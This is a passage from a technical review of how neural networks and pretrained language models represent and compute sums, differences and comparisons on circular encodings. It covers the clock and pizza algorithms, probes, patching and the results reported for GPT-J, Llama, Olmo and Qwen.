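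which runs from 4 when the two points coincide to 0 when they are opposite each other. The divisor then depends on the difference between the operands. An entry of the vector that had the same value for every prompt now varies with cos(α − β), so a linear probe on the normalised vector can recover much of that cosine. If the model lays the second circle into the plane as a mirror image, with the sign of sin β reversed, the divisor depends on cos(α + β) instead.

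### Building the cosine of a sum from squares

Squaring is the easiest nonlinearity to work through by hand, and many theoretical studies of modular addition use networks whose hidden units square their inputs. Kam and colleagues use the identity cos α cos β = ¼[(cos α + cos β)² − (cos α − cos β)²]. For August plus six months, where the cosines are −0.5 and −1, this gives ¼(2.25 − 0.25) = 0.5. The same identity applied to the sines, −0.87 and 0, gives ¼(0.75 − 0.75) = 0. Subtracting the second product from the first gives cos(α + β) = 0.5, the cosine of February's angle.

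This takes four squaring units, but two are enough if the network can read the operands separately:

(cos α + cos β)² + (sin α − sin β)² = 2 + 2cos(α + β)

For the same example the squares are 2.25 and 0.75. They add up to 3, and subtracting 2 and halving gives 0.5 again.

Even one unit produces part of the answer. Kam and colleagues point out that the square of a sum of cosines contains the cosine of the summed angle directly. Written out,

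(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½cos 2α + ½cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

A linear probe that saw only this unit could already predict cos(α + β) with an R² of 0.4.

### The clock network

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* gives the first detailed account of such a network. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers. The model has four attention heads, 512 ReLU units and no normalisation layers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

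The trained network places the numbers 0 to 112 on several circles. On circle k, each number sits k/113 of a full turn past the previous one. The network relies on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs more than one because some answers are hard to tell apart on a single circle. On circle 14, numbers that are 8 apart almost coincide (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.998), but on circle 35 they lie nearly opposite each other (−0.990).

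The network computes the cosine and sine of α + β on each circle. The output layer uses these values to score every possible answer and sums the scores across the five circles. Later work calls this the clock algorithm because the angles add like the hands of a clock.

A linear probe could read the sum from the MLP activations. The output layer takes almost all of its information from ten directions in these activations, one cosine and one sine for each circle. Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto each direction and fitted the result with a single multiple of cos(α + β) or sin(α + β). The fits explained 93.2 to 98.2 per cent of the variance, and 92.7 to 99.3 per cent in four further training runs.

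The network also depends on these directions. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP activations halved the loss (the measure of error used in training). Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

For two of the five circles, a probe should be able to read part of the sum even earlier, after attention. In every head, the weight on the first operand follows the pattern ½ + γ(cos α − cos β), up to a shift of the starting angle. This pattern explains 98 to 99 per cent of the variance. One head has this pattern on circle 35 and another on circle 52. Each also passes on values from the circle that determines its weights, so these two heads multiply the operands' encodings. The products contain unwanted terms, as in the squaring example. If a probe can subtract the terms that are linear in the two encodings, its best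 R² after attention is 2/3 for one coordinate of the summed angle and 0.4 for the other.

The remaining two heads do not multiply in effect. Their weights on the first operand add up to almost exactly 1 and their value vectors are nearly the same, so the products cancel:

A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b) + (1 − A)·v(a) + A·v(b) = v(a) + v(b)

Together they only add the two operand vectors, which strengthens all five circles. The MLP therefore has to do nearly all of the mixing on circles 14, 41 and 42, so a linear probe placed before it should recover almost no information about the sum from those circles.

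### The pizza network

A network can solve the task without multiplication in attention. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In one version, they replaced the attention weights with constants, so attention could only add the operand vectors. This network also placed its numbers on circles but solved the task by a different method, which the researchers call the pizza algorithm.

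It starts from a property of two points on the same circle:

φ(a) + φ(b) = 2cos((α − β)/2) · φ((a + b)/2)

The sum of the two points lies on a line through the centre at half the angle α + β, and its position along that line depends on the difference between the operands. For August plus six months, the sum is (−1.5, −0.87), which points towards 210 degrees. For January plus one month, it is (1.73, 1), which points towards 30 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both sums lie on the same line, as does the sum for every other pair that leads to February. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines divide the disc like slices of a pizza.

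To find the line, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the point is on, and absolute values do this:

|cos α + cos β| − |sin α + sin β| ≈ 2|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β)

The formula relies on |cos t| − |sin t| being close to cos 2t. The match is rough at some angles. For the two February pairs, the left-hand side is 0.63 and 0.73, and the right-hand side is 0.87 and 1. But over the whole circle, a cosine of the right period accounts for 99 per cent of the variance of |cos t| − |sin t|. Trained networks use many more units and come closer. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced one circle through 44 ReLU units and found that the units' combined output nearly matched a cosine of the summed angle.

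The algorithm loses information about the answer when the factor |cos((α − β)/2)| is zero, which happens when the operands are opposite each other on the circle and their vectors cancel. For example, March plus nine months is December and April plus ten months is February, but on a 12-month circle both pairs add to exactly (0, 0). With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce weak signals.

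This weakness let the researchers tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the operands and to 32.8 per cent overall. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the remaining outputs, while the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference.

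A linear probe on a pizza network before the MLP sees only a weighted sum of the two operand vectors, from which it can recover nothing of cos(α + β). After the ReLU units it can recover most of it, though not all. A circuit that follows the pizza formula outputs cos(α + β) multiplied by a factor that varies with the difference between the operands. Since a probe can only apply a constant weight, its best R² from one circle is

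(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

where 2/π is the average of the factor and 1/2 the average of its square.

A second circle can recover most of this loss. Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network had a companion that turns twice as fast. On the companion circle, the sum of the two operand points equals 2cos(α − β) times the point at angle α + β. This sum alone has an R² of zero for cos(α + β), as every additive readout must. But if the probe subtracts the right amount of it from the pizza output, the varying factor becomes much closer to constant and the best R² rises to 0.99. The same subtraction could help the network's own output layer, and the companions do enter the output with a negative sign. But they mattered little by the end of training, since removing them lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent.

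Which algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. When the researchers gradually varied the attention weights from constant to normal, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched later, and one very wide network learned the pizza algorithm even with normal attention. Clock and pizza are two well-understood solutions, but many networks learned neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers.

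They may have more in common than their formulas suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that units in both kinds of network respond strongly to numbers at nearly regular intervals. For example, a unit on circle 15 of a network that adds modulo 59 responds to roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 ≈ 3.93. Groups of units with different intervals together identify the answer, much as a few remainders determine a number in the Chinese remainder theorem. A probe would still distinguish the two kinds of network, because only the pizza output weakens as the operands approach opposite sides of the circle.

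### A direct test before and after the MLP

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, fitted linear probes before and after the MLP that does the addition. Their transformer adds modulo 59, and each operand can be a number or a letter that stands for one. For example, a prompt might assign 17 to f and 42 to a, then ask for f + 19, which is 36. The model has two single-head attention layers followed by one MLP. It has no normalisation layers, so only attention or the MLP can combine the operands.

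During training, the researchers withheld about 30 per cent of the number pairs, in every form they could take, and kept certain letters out of the first or second position in the addition. Test accuracy was above 98 per cent for prompts with zero, one or two letters. It was 99.4 per cent on the withheld pairs and 99.6 per cent on letters in positions where they had not appeared during training.

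In the first attention layer, each assigned number picks up the letter in front of it, and the "=" position picks up the two operands in the question. The second layer uses this information to match each letter in the question with its assigned number, so its head at the "=" position attends to the two numbers and passes on a value vector for each. Exoo and colleagues compared the residual stream just before the MLP with the sum of these two value vectors. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was very close to 1, but it was much lower when the operands were randomly shuffled. Prompts that asked for the same addition, whether with letters or numbers, also had very similar activations at this point.

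Linear probes predicted the model's output when fitted after the MLP, but not before it. A reduced network with only the value vectors, the MLP and the output layer gave the right answer for all but two of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers (99.94 per cent). The plain sum of the operand vectors is therefore enough for the MLP to find the answer.

Each of these results covers a gap in the others. A high cosine similarity does not rule out a small interaction. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ in a component that holds 2 per cent of the squared length, and a probe can amplify that component. The probes test for such an interaction, but the paper reports only whether they succeeded or failed, not their accuracy. Accuracy figures would have helped to interpret the failures. If the operand vectors included a line encoding, a linear classifier could reach about 75 per cent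 on this task without any mixing by the model. Accuracy near the chance level of 1.7 per cent would suggest that the vectors contained only circles.

The inputs to the MLP's units do suggest circles. The unit that the researchers show in detail receives almost exactly a cosine of one operand plus a cosine of the other, each with its own shift. The squaring networks that theorists study receive the same input. Exoo and colleagues' own theoretical analysis uses an idealised MLP with squaring units, which gives a score of 2 to the answer a + b and a score of 1 to both a + a and b + b. For 7 and 9, that means 2 points for 16 and 1 point each for 14 and 18. The two wrong candidates come from the terms cos 2α and cos 2β in the expanded square. They don't change the output, because the model chooses the answer with the highest score.

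### Why the sum becomes linear

In all these networks, the sum becomes linearly readable just before the linear output layer that uses it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* argues that the output layer is the reason. Its central theorem covers any quantity f that a linear component can decode from the activation h, meaning that w·h = g(f) in every context for some fixed weights w and function g. Two prompts with the same value of f therefore have the same w·h, and their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So the part of the activation that carries f to the output lies in the same subspace in every context.

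The proof is short because the theorem already assumes that a linear component can decode the quantity. The theorem therefore explains little about how a network forms a sum, and it does not constrain activations that feed directly into an MLP. In the networks above, for example, the MLPs recover the sum from activations where a linear probe cannot.

The paper's experiment tests the role of the linear output layer more directly by replacing it with an MLP. The task was division modulo 97, and the linear probe's errors did not affect the two-layer transformer. The transformer reached about 95 per cent accuracy and the probe about 20 per cent. With a linear output layer, this gap could not occur at the last layer, because a probe could copy the output layer's weights and match the model's accuracy.

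Since the probe succeeded only in the runs with circular embeddings, the paper concludes that a linear output layer requires linear structure, while a nonlinear one only allows it. This is convincing for the scores of the possible answers, which must be linear functions of the last activations if the output layer is linear, but it doesn't follow that the network must use circles. All of Zhong and colleagues' networks had linear output layers, and about two thirds of the one-layer transformers that solved the task did so without clearly circular embeddings.

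### Probing for intermediate sums and differences

A network may also compute a compound quantity as an intermediate step, where no output layer forces its encoding to be linear. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, looked for such steps in a one-layer transformer trained to compute a² − b² modulo 113. The network could square each operand and subtract, or it could compute a + b and a − b and multiply them, since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b).

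The researchers compared linear and nonlinear probes with a new method called circuit probing. An ordinary probe adds a trained readout to the model, whereas circuit probing searches for a subset of the units in one attention block or MLP whose output already groups the prompts by the variable's value. To classify a new prompt, it compares the output of these units with one stored example for each value and picks the nearest. Removing the units shows whether the model relies on them.

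These are the accuracies after the attention block, where guessing would give about 1 per cent for a + b and a − b:

| Method | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |

All three methods support the first route, but the linear probes are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Each square depends on a single operand, so a linear probe can recover it from a rich enough encoding of that operand even if the network never computes the square. Lepori and colleagues demonstrated this with a different network, trained on a² + b, a task that doesn't require b². Linear and nonlinear probes both recovered b² with 100 per cent accuracy. Circuit probing reached 54.9 per cent, close to the 50 per cent it can reach by recognising b alone.

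Interventions gave better evidence for the squares. Removing the units that circuit probing had selected for a² or −b² cut the model's accuracy from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent. Circuit probing selected no units for a + b or a − b. The researchers also used a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace where patching changes the output as changing a hypothesised variable would. Patching had the predicted effect in 98 per cent of cases for a² and 99 per cent for −b², but in only 1 per cent for the sum and the difference.

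A linear probe cannot recover the modular sum a + b when the activations encode a and b separately, which explains its score of zero. A nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units could in principle calculate the sum, so its score of 1 per cent needs a different explanation. It would have to learn modular addition from examples, and the network of Nanda and colleagues needed about 10,000 passes through its training data before it could add unseen pairs. The probes of Lepori and colleagues had 100 passes. A nonlinear probe can therefore fail because it has not learned the calculation, even when the activations contain both operands.

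The extra flexibility of nonlinear probes can also lead to the opposite error. In a third experiment, one network learned two tasks, each using two of the three numbers in the prompt. Linear probes and circuit probing found the two relevant remainders but not the irrelevant one. Nonlinear probes reliably recovered all three, so their success did not show which remainders the network used and which were merely present in its activations.

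## Do pretrained language models form sums of periodic quantities?

A small transformer that has learned only modular addition has to combine its operands to get the answer. A pretrained language model could instead recall common sums from its training text, or add the operands as positions on a line rather than as angles on circles. To find out whether it uses circles, researchers look mainly at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer.

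### A helix for the sum in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave three models all 10,000 problems a + b with operands from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. The researchers then described the activation at the last token with the same nine values they had used for single numbers, but computed from the sum:

h = C · B(a + b)

For 6 + 8, B(14) contains nine values, which are the number 14 and its two coordinates on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fit was tested by patching it into the last token of a different addition problem and measuring how much the score of the original problem's answer rose. At some layers of GPT-J, the fit from these nine values restored the answer better than the first 27 principal components of the real activation.

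The circular part of this fit is good evidence that GPT-J has combined the operands. The numbers from 0 to 99 cover whole cycles of all four periods, so across the full set of problems no additive function of a and b correlates with the cosine or sine of the sum. If the last token held only separate encodings of a and b, the circular terms would have zero weight in the fit, leaving only the linear term.

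A line alone would be too imprecise to account for GPT-J's addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add. For sums below 100, the line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The line's low accuracy is about what one would expect from its fit. On the numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6, which rises to 2.2 when two readings are added. If the errors follow a bell curve, the total rounds to the correct whole number about 18 per cent of the time.

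GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers on circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were exactly 10 too high. An error of 10 does not change a number's position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10.

### Which parts of GPT-J build the sum

To find the components responsible, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched attention heads and MLPs at the last token. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads produced 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. Five heads late in the network pass the helix for a + b to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, carry all three helices and may help compute the sum.

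MLPs do most of the computation. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs gave 95 per cent of the effect of patching them all. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b describes the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and later layers mostly use this helix to influence the score of each possible answer.

GPT-J solved 80 per cent of the prompts when the researchers fixed all but about 1 per cent of its MLP units at their averages. They modelled the input to each remaining unit as a combination of linear and cosine functions of a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these modelled ones preserved about 75 per cent of the performance. The inputs depend mainly on a and b separately in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in a + b become more important in later layers.

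Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence shows that GPT-J forms the sum, but not which formula it uses. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identity for cos(α + β), as in the clock algorithm, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate this calculation in the model. A helix for the sum does not confirm their hypothesis, because the pizza algorithm also produces an approximate cosine of α + β.

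The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggested that Llama's gated MLPs might allow a different method.

### Before and after one MLP in Llama

Feucht and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B more closely, using ordinary addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours. The number of months, days or hours to add (the offset) went up to two full cycles. For example, the month questions covered every starting month and every offset from 1 to 24.

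Llama did much better when the answer did not wrap around. It solved every month question whose sum was at most 12, but only 55.0 per cent of the others. For hours, the figures were 100 and 60.6 per cent. If the model simply rotated a point around the circle of months, January plus four months would be no easier than November plus four.

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the subspaces that hold the operands and the result at the last token. For example, suppose the prompt is "two months after April" and the researchers patch in the starting month from "six months after October". If the patched subspace contains only the starting month, the answer should become December, two months after October. They ran the search only on prompts that Llama answers correctly and tested the subspaces on 512 pairs held out from training.

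The operand columns in this table show how often the swap worked just before the layer 18 MLP, and the result column shows how often it worked just after.

| Task | Prompts | Model accuracy | Start, or a (before) | Offset, or b (before) | Result (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
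| Addition | 10,000 | 97.2% | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For the three calendar and clock tasks, the operands occupy small, nearly separate subspaces just before the MLP. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 points, so the model no longer relies on that operand by itself. On ordinary addition, the operands are already hard to separate before this MLP, which suggests some mixing happens earlier.

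The result column doesn't show by itself that the MLP has produced a sum, or which sum, because swapping both operands at once would also change the answer.

### The model finds 14 before it finds February

Patching between tasks can show the form of the sum. Feucht and colleagues identified the result subspaces for months and for addition, then patched the activation within both from one kind of prompt into the other. If Llama computes six months after August as 6 + 8, these activations should be interchangeable between the two prompts.

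Pretrained language models largely do form these sums. Patching activations from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February, because later layers converted 14 into the second month. Across the three cyclic tasks, such patches at layer 18 gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time, and on the month task the patched model did about as well as the unpatched one.

In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. Such patches gave the right sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. The patched model never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, yet the patched model gave different numbers for them. The activation at layer 18 therefore still contains the ordinary sum, which the model has not yet reduced to a month.

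When Llama gave the wrong month, patching still recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. For example, the model gave the wrong answer for twenty months after October, but the patched addition prompt returned 30, the correct sum of 10 + 20. Many of its errors must therefore arise when it converts the sum into a month.

The answers that were 100 too large also fit a representation on circles. The researchers found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions because those questions never require it.

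Weekdays fit less well. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Linear probes for the sum

If a model represents the sum on circles, linear probes should recover it. Feucht and colleagues tested this at each layer by training probes on addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of 2π(a + b)/T.

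The sum begins to appear around layer 15, where the operands reach the last token. It is clearest at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Separate encodings of the operands could explain almost none of the variance at these periods, so the probes are recovering a sum the model has formed.

At longer periods the signal is strong but spreads over neighbouring values of T. This is partly unavoidable because the largest sum is only 398. Over that range, waves with periods of 98 and 100 move out of step by less than a tenth of a turn, compared with more than three and a half turns for periods of 10 and 11. A probe can therefore identify period 10 much more precisely than period 100. Feucht and colleagues chose 50 and 100 from the longer periods partly because people write numbers in base 10.

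Applied without retraining to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the same probes again produced circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work by the interpretability company where it took place, goes through the August example one circle at a time:

| Period | August (8) | Six months (6) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
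| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The numbers 4, 14, 24 and 34 fall at the same point on each of these three circles. A circle of period 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24, and one of period 50 separates it from 34.

### Twenty-eight units that add

The MLP of layer 18 performs most of this computation with very few units. Feucht and colleagues found 28 units, about 0.2 per cent of the total, whose output lies largely in the result subspace for addition. The units that met the same criterion for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except for one unit for hours.

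The 28 units fall into six groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A unit in the period-5 group, for example, responds to every fifth sum and writes to the directions that the period-5 probes read. The outputs of the units in each group add up to a vector that points roughly to the correct position on the circle for that period.

The researchers set these 28 units to zero, and then separately set all the other units in the same MLP to zero:

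| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 units | Without the 28 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

When the model did addition with only the 28 units, most of the extra errors involved two large operands, so the set probably lacks some units with long periods. Without the 28 units, accuracy is still well above chance (0.5 per cent for addition and 8.3 per cent for months), so other parts of the model must carry some information about the answer.

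These units give more direct evidence for the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. A gated unit multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and in 17 of the 28 units one reading depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one period-5 unit, the first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5 and the second is high when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by 5, so their product is an interaction between the two operands. On ordinary addition, however, both readings in every unit respond to both operands. Feucht and colleagues also did not show that the units follow the trigonometric identity term by term.

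Two of the units handle parity. Setting only these two to zero moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The short period therefore makes the sum more precise, as it does for single numbers.

### Steering and its tenfold scaling

Feucht and colleagues also used the probes to change the sum. For example, four months after March is July, because 3 + 4 = 7. To change the answer to June, they moved the activation to the angle for 6 on each circle and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Averaged over all prompts, this shifted probability to the intended answer for all four tasks, even though the probes were trained only on addition.

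This required enlarging each circle to ten times its normal radius. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

The model does not normally produce points so far from the centre, so the experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions, but not that the circles at their normal size determine the answer. Goodfire acknowledges the enlargement in a footnote and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The patches between tasks are stronger evidence because they use activations from real prompts at their normal size.

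### Why a probe for the month fails at layer 18

Llama forms the sum several layers before probes can reliably find the answer month. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for the 12-month circle at the last token and could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25. A researcher who looked only for the answer month at layer 18 could therefore wrongly conclude that Llama had not yet combined the operands.

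The probe fails because its target is a different function of the sum from the one the model encodes. Sums of 2 and 14 both mean February, so they share a point on a 12-month circle. On the model's period-10 circle, 2 is at 72 degrees and 14 is at 144. A probe for the month would have to map these two points to the same place, and do the same for every other pair of sums that differ by 12. No weighted sum of Llama's circles at layer 18 can do this exactly. The model must therefore apply a nonlinear step later, when it converts the sum to a month, but Feucht and colleagues did not study how this conversion works.

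The comparison between the two kinds of probe is not quite fair, because the probes for the month circle used only the five leading principal components, while the probes for the sum used all 4,096 activations. A month probe that used all the activations might have had partial success at layer 18. The sum runs only from 2 to 36 in the 288 month questions, and over such a short range a period-10 circle stays roughly in phase with a period-12 circle. A linear readout of the period-10 circle alone would reach an average R² of about 0.50 for the cosine and sine of the month.

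A researcher who relies only on a probe for the month would miss the sum 14 if the probe failed, and could wrongly conclude that the model had already computed February if it partly succeeded. The researcher can avoid both mistakes by also fitting probes for other periods and for the ordinary sum, then patching to check which of these quantities the later layers use.

### Single digits of a sum

The digits of a sum are compound quantities too. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, probed for them in small transformers trained from scratch on three-digit addition. Some models output the answer as one token, and others output it digit by digit, starting with the units.

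At the "=" sign, linear probes on the last layer could read all three digits in the models that wrote whole numbers. In the models that wrote single digits, the probes could read only the units digit, which comes first. Their accuracy for the tens digit was 11 to 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

The score is so low that the operands' tens digits had probably not reached the "=" sign as numbers encoded along lines. If the activation there held the last two digits of each operand in this form, a linear classifier could find the tens digit of the sum in about 75 per cent of cases, even if the model had not combined the operands.

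When the models wrote the hundreds digit first, they had to account for any carry from the lower digits before writing those digits. In this setting, probe accuracy for the tens digit rose to 29 per cent in the model that read its input digit by digit and 69 per cent in the model that read whole numbers. For the units digit, the figures were 13 and 56 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the models partly compute later digits in advance. That may be true, but all four scores are below 75 per cent, so a linear probe could in principle have reached them from separately encoded operands.

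Nonlinear and circular probes gave similar results to linear ones, with one exception. In the model that read and wrote whole numbers, an MLP probe recovered the units digit far better than a linear one. The model itself got this digit right 85.7 per cent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the model's own errors and partly to a possible nonlinear encoding. Such an encoding is plausible because the output layer scores each whole number separately, so it does not need one direction shared by every number that ends in 4. As with the month in Llama, a linear probe can miss one form of the sum even when the model can produce the sum.

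### Carries

Linear probes recover carries much more easily than the digits of a sum. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) fitted linear probes to two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in its fine-tuning and one from the end. The probes recovered the carry into and out of each column with similar accuracy in both versions. Accuracy also changed little from layer to layer, so the results do not identify a layer where the model computes the carry.

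A linear probe could calculate these carries itself. Two digits produce a carry when their sum is at least 10, so if the activation encodes each digit along a line, the probe can add them and check whether the total exceeds 9.5. This gives the right answer for all 100 pairs of digits. The same method works for a carry that depends on several columns, as long as the probe can read the lower digits of both operands.

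Dalton then tried to change the carries inside the model. A successful intervention would change only one digit of the answer. Steering along the probe directions did not work reliably. On 64 test pairs, DAS produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for the early version and 12.5 per cent for the final one. Patching whole activations at layer 27 succeeded in none of 64 cases.

These failures may mean that the probes computed the carry themselves and that the model does not represent it separately. Dalton also suggests that the model may spread the carry over many places or encode it nonlinearly, or that the interventions may have targeted the wrong positions. Probing for the answer digit would be more informative than probing for the carry. When all operand digits are equally common, a linear classifier that receives the operands separately cannot exceed 75 per cent accuracy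 on the answer digit, so a higher score at the end of the prompt would show that the model had combined the operands.

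## Do language models form differences, or only hold the two quantities side by side?

Probes showed convincingly that Llama forms a sum because they found the sum encoded on circles, which a weighted sum of the separate operands' encodings could not produce. Most of the evidence on differences comes from tasks where the operands are encoded along lines, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. A linear probe can subtract one of these linear encodings from the other itself, so its success doesn't show that the model has subtracted.

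### Which differences a probe can produce by itself

Some properties of a difference are much easier to recover with a linear probe than others. The table gives the highest R² a linear probe could reach from separate encodings of a and b when a and b are independent and uniform on the integers from 0 to 99.

| Target | Highest R² |
|---|---|
| a − b | 1 |
| Whether a is larger than b (1 or 0) | 0.67 |
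| Size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 0.20 |
| Whether a − b is exactly 5 (1 or 0) | 0.001 |

The score of 0.67 for the larger number understates what a probe can do, because a linear classifier can pick the larger number in every pair by checking whether a − b is above zero. This works even if the model doesn't space the numbers evenly. If it stores f(a) and f(b) for any increasing function f, such as a logarithm, then f(a) − f(b) is positive exactly when a is larger. Probes for the sign of a − b, such as those in *Can LLMs Subtract Numbers?* (2025), also only need to detect which number is larger, so they could succeed even if the model holds the two numbers separately and never forms their difference.

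The size of the gap, and whether it is exactly 5, are harder to recover because the effect of a depends on b. Raising a from 50 to 51 widens the gap if b is 20 and narrows it if b is 80. If each operand were encoded only along a line, a linear probe would get an R² of 0 for the size of the gap, and richer encodings of the separate operands could raise that only to 0.20. Detecting a gap of exactly 5 is almost impossible without a step that combines the operands.

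When quantities are encoded as angles on circles, subtraction is no harder than addition, since reversing the sign of sin β turns one into the other. A model may still not use the difference between two quantities, as Lepori and colleagues found with a small transformer they trained on a² − b².

### Comparing two numbers in Qwen

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traced how the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The prompt gave one worked example, then asked for "the maximum of" a and b. Qwen answered correctly for every ordered pair of different two-digit numbers.

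At the position of the first number, the activations in layer 13 form a curve, as the helix would suggest. But one direction within that curve is enough to control the comparison. An attention head in layer 14 copies the position along this direction to the token where b ends. It attends to a whatever its value, so it moves the number without comparing it to anything. The residual stream there already encodes b along another direction, and the two contributions add up:

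x = v₁f₁(a) + v₂f₂(b)

Here f₁ and f₂ rise almost steadily with the number, and v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. Each pair of numbers is therefore a point in a plane, with a along one axis and b along the other. A straight line in this plane separates the pairs where a is larger from those where b is larger.

A linear probe can thus identify the larger number before any part of the model has compared them.

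To test whether Qwen uses this plane, Hindupur and colleagues patched activations between prompts. For example, they ran the model on 99 and 61, where the first number is larger, and on 12 and 61, where the second is. They then copied only the component along one direction from the first run into the second. The patched model answered 12, so it treated the first number as larger but took the digits of its answer from the second prompt. At this stage the direction controls which position the model treats as holding the larger number, and the model retrieves the value later.

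The table shows how often such patches produced the predicted answer on 400 held-out cases. The two runs differ in their first number in the middle column and in their second number in the last column.

| Patched component | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, in the output of the copying head | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| v₂ | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| v₁ and v₂, patched separately | 67.5% | 88.0% |
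| The whole plane | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Comparison direction in layer 15 | 100.0% | 65.0% |

The zeros show that each direction carries only one of the two numbers. Patching v₁ in the residual stream instead of the head's output raised its score from 46 to 71 per cent, so other parts of the model probably also write along v₁. Two separate patches come fairly close to the effect of patching the whole plane. This supports the additive formula. Hindupur and colleagues had found v₁ in the head's output and v₂ in the layer before it, so the model might not have simply added them.

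They also set the activation's two coordinates in the plane directly to the average values for chosen numbers, across a nine-by-nine grid of combinations, and recorded which operand the model named. The answer changed roughly at the separating line.

### From two coordinates to a yes or no

Qwen does further work on the order of the numbers in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15, even though a linear probe can already read that order from the plane. Hindupur and colleagues found 12 units, six in each layer, that matter for the comparison. When they held these units at their original values, patching the plane became much less effective.

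In layer 14, some units respond when the numbers fall within a certain region, for example when a and b are close together. Others respond to the order of the numbers, but only within such a region. The units in layer 15 combine these local results and respond positively when b is larger and negatively when a is larger, across the whole range. Several of them write to a single direction in the residual stream, which then takes one of two values depending on which number is larger.

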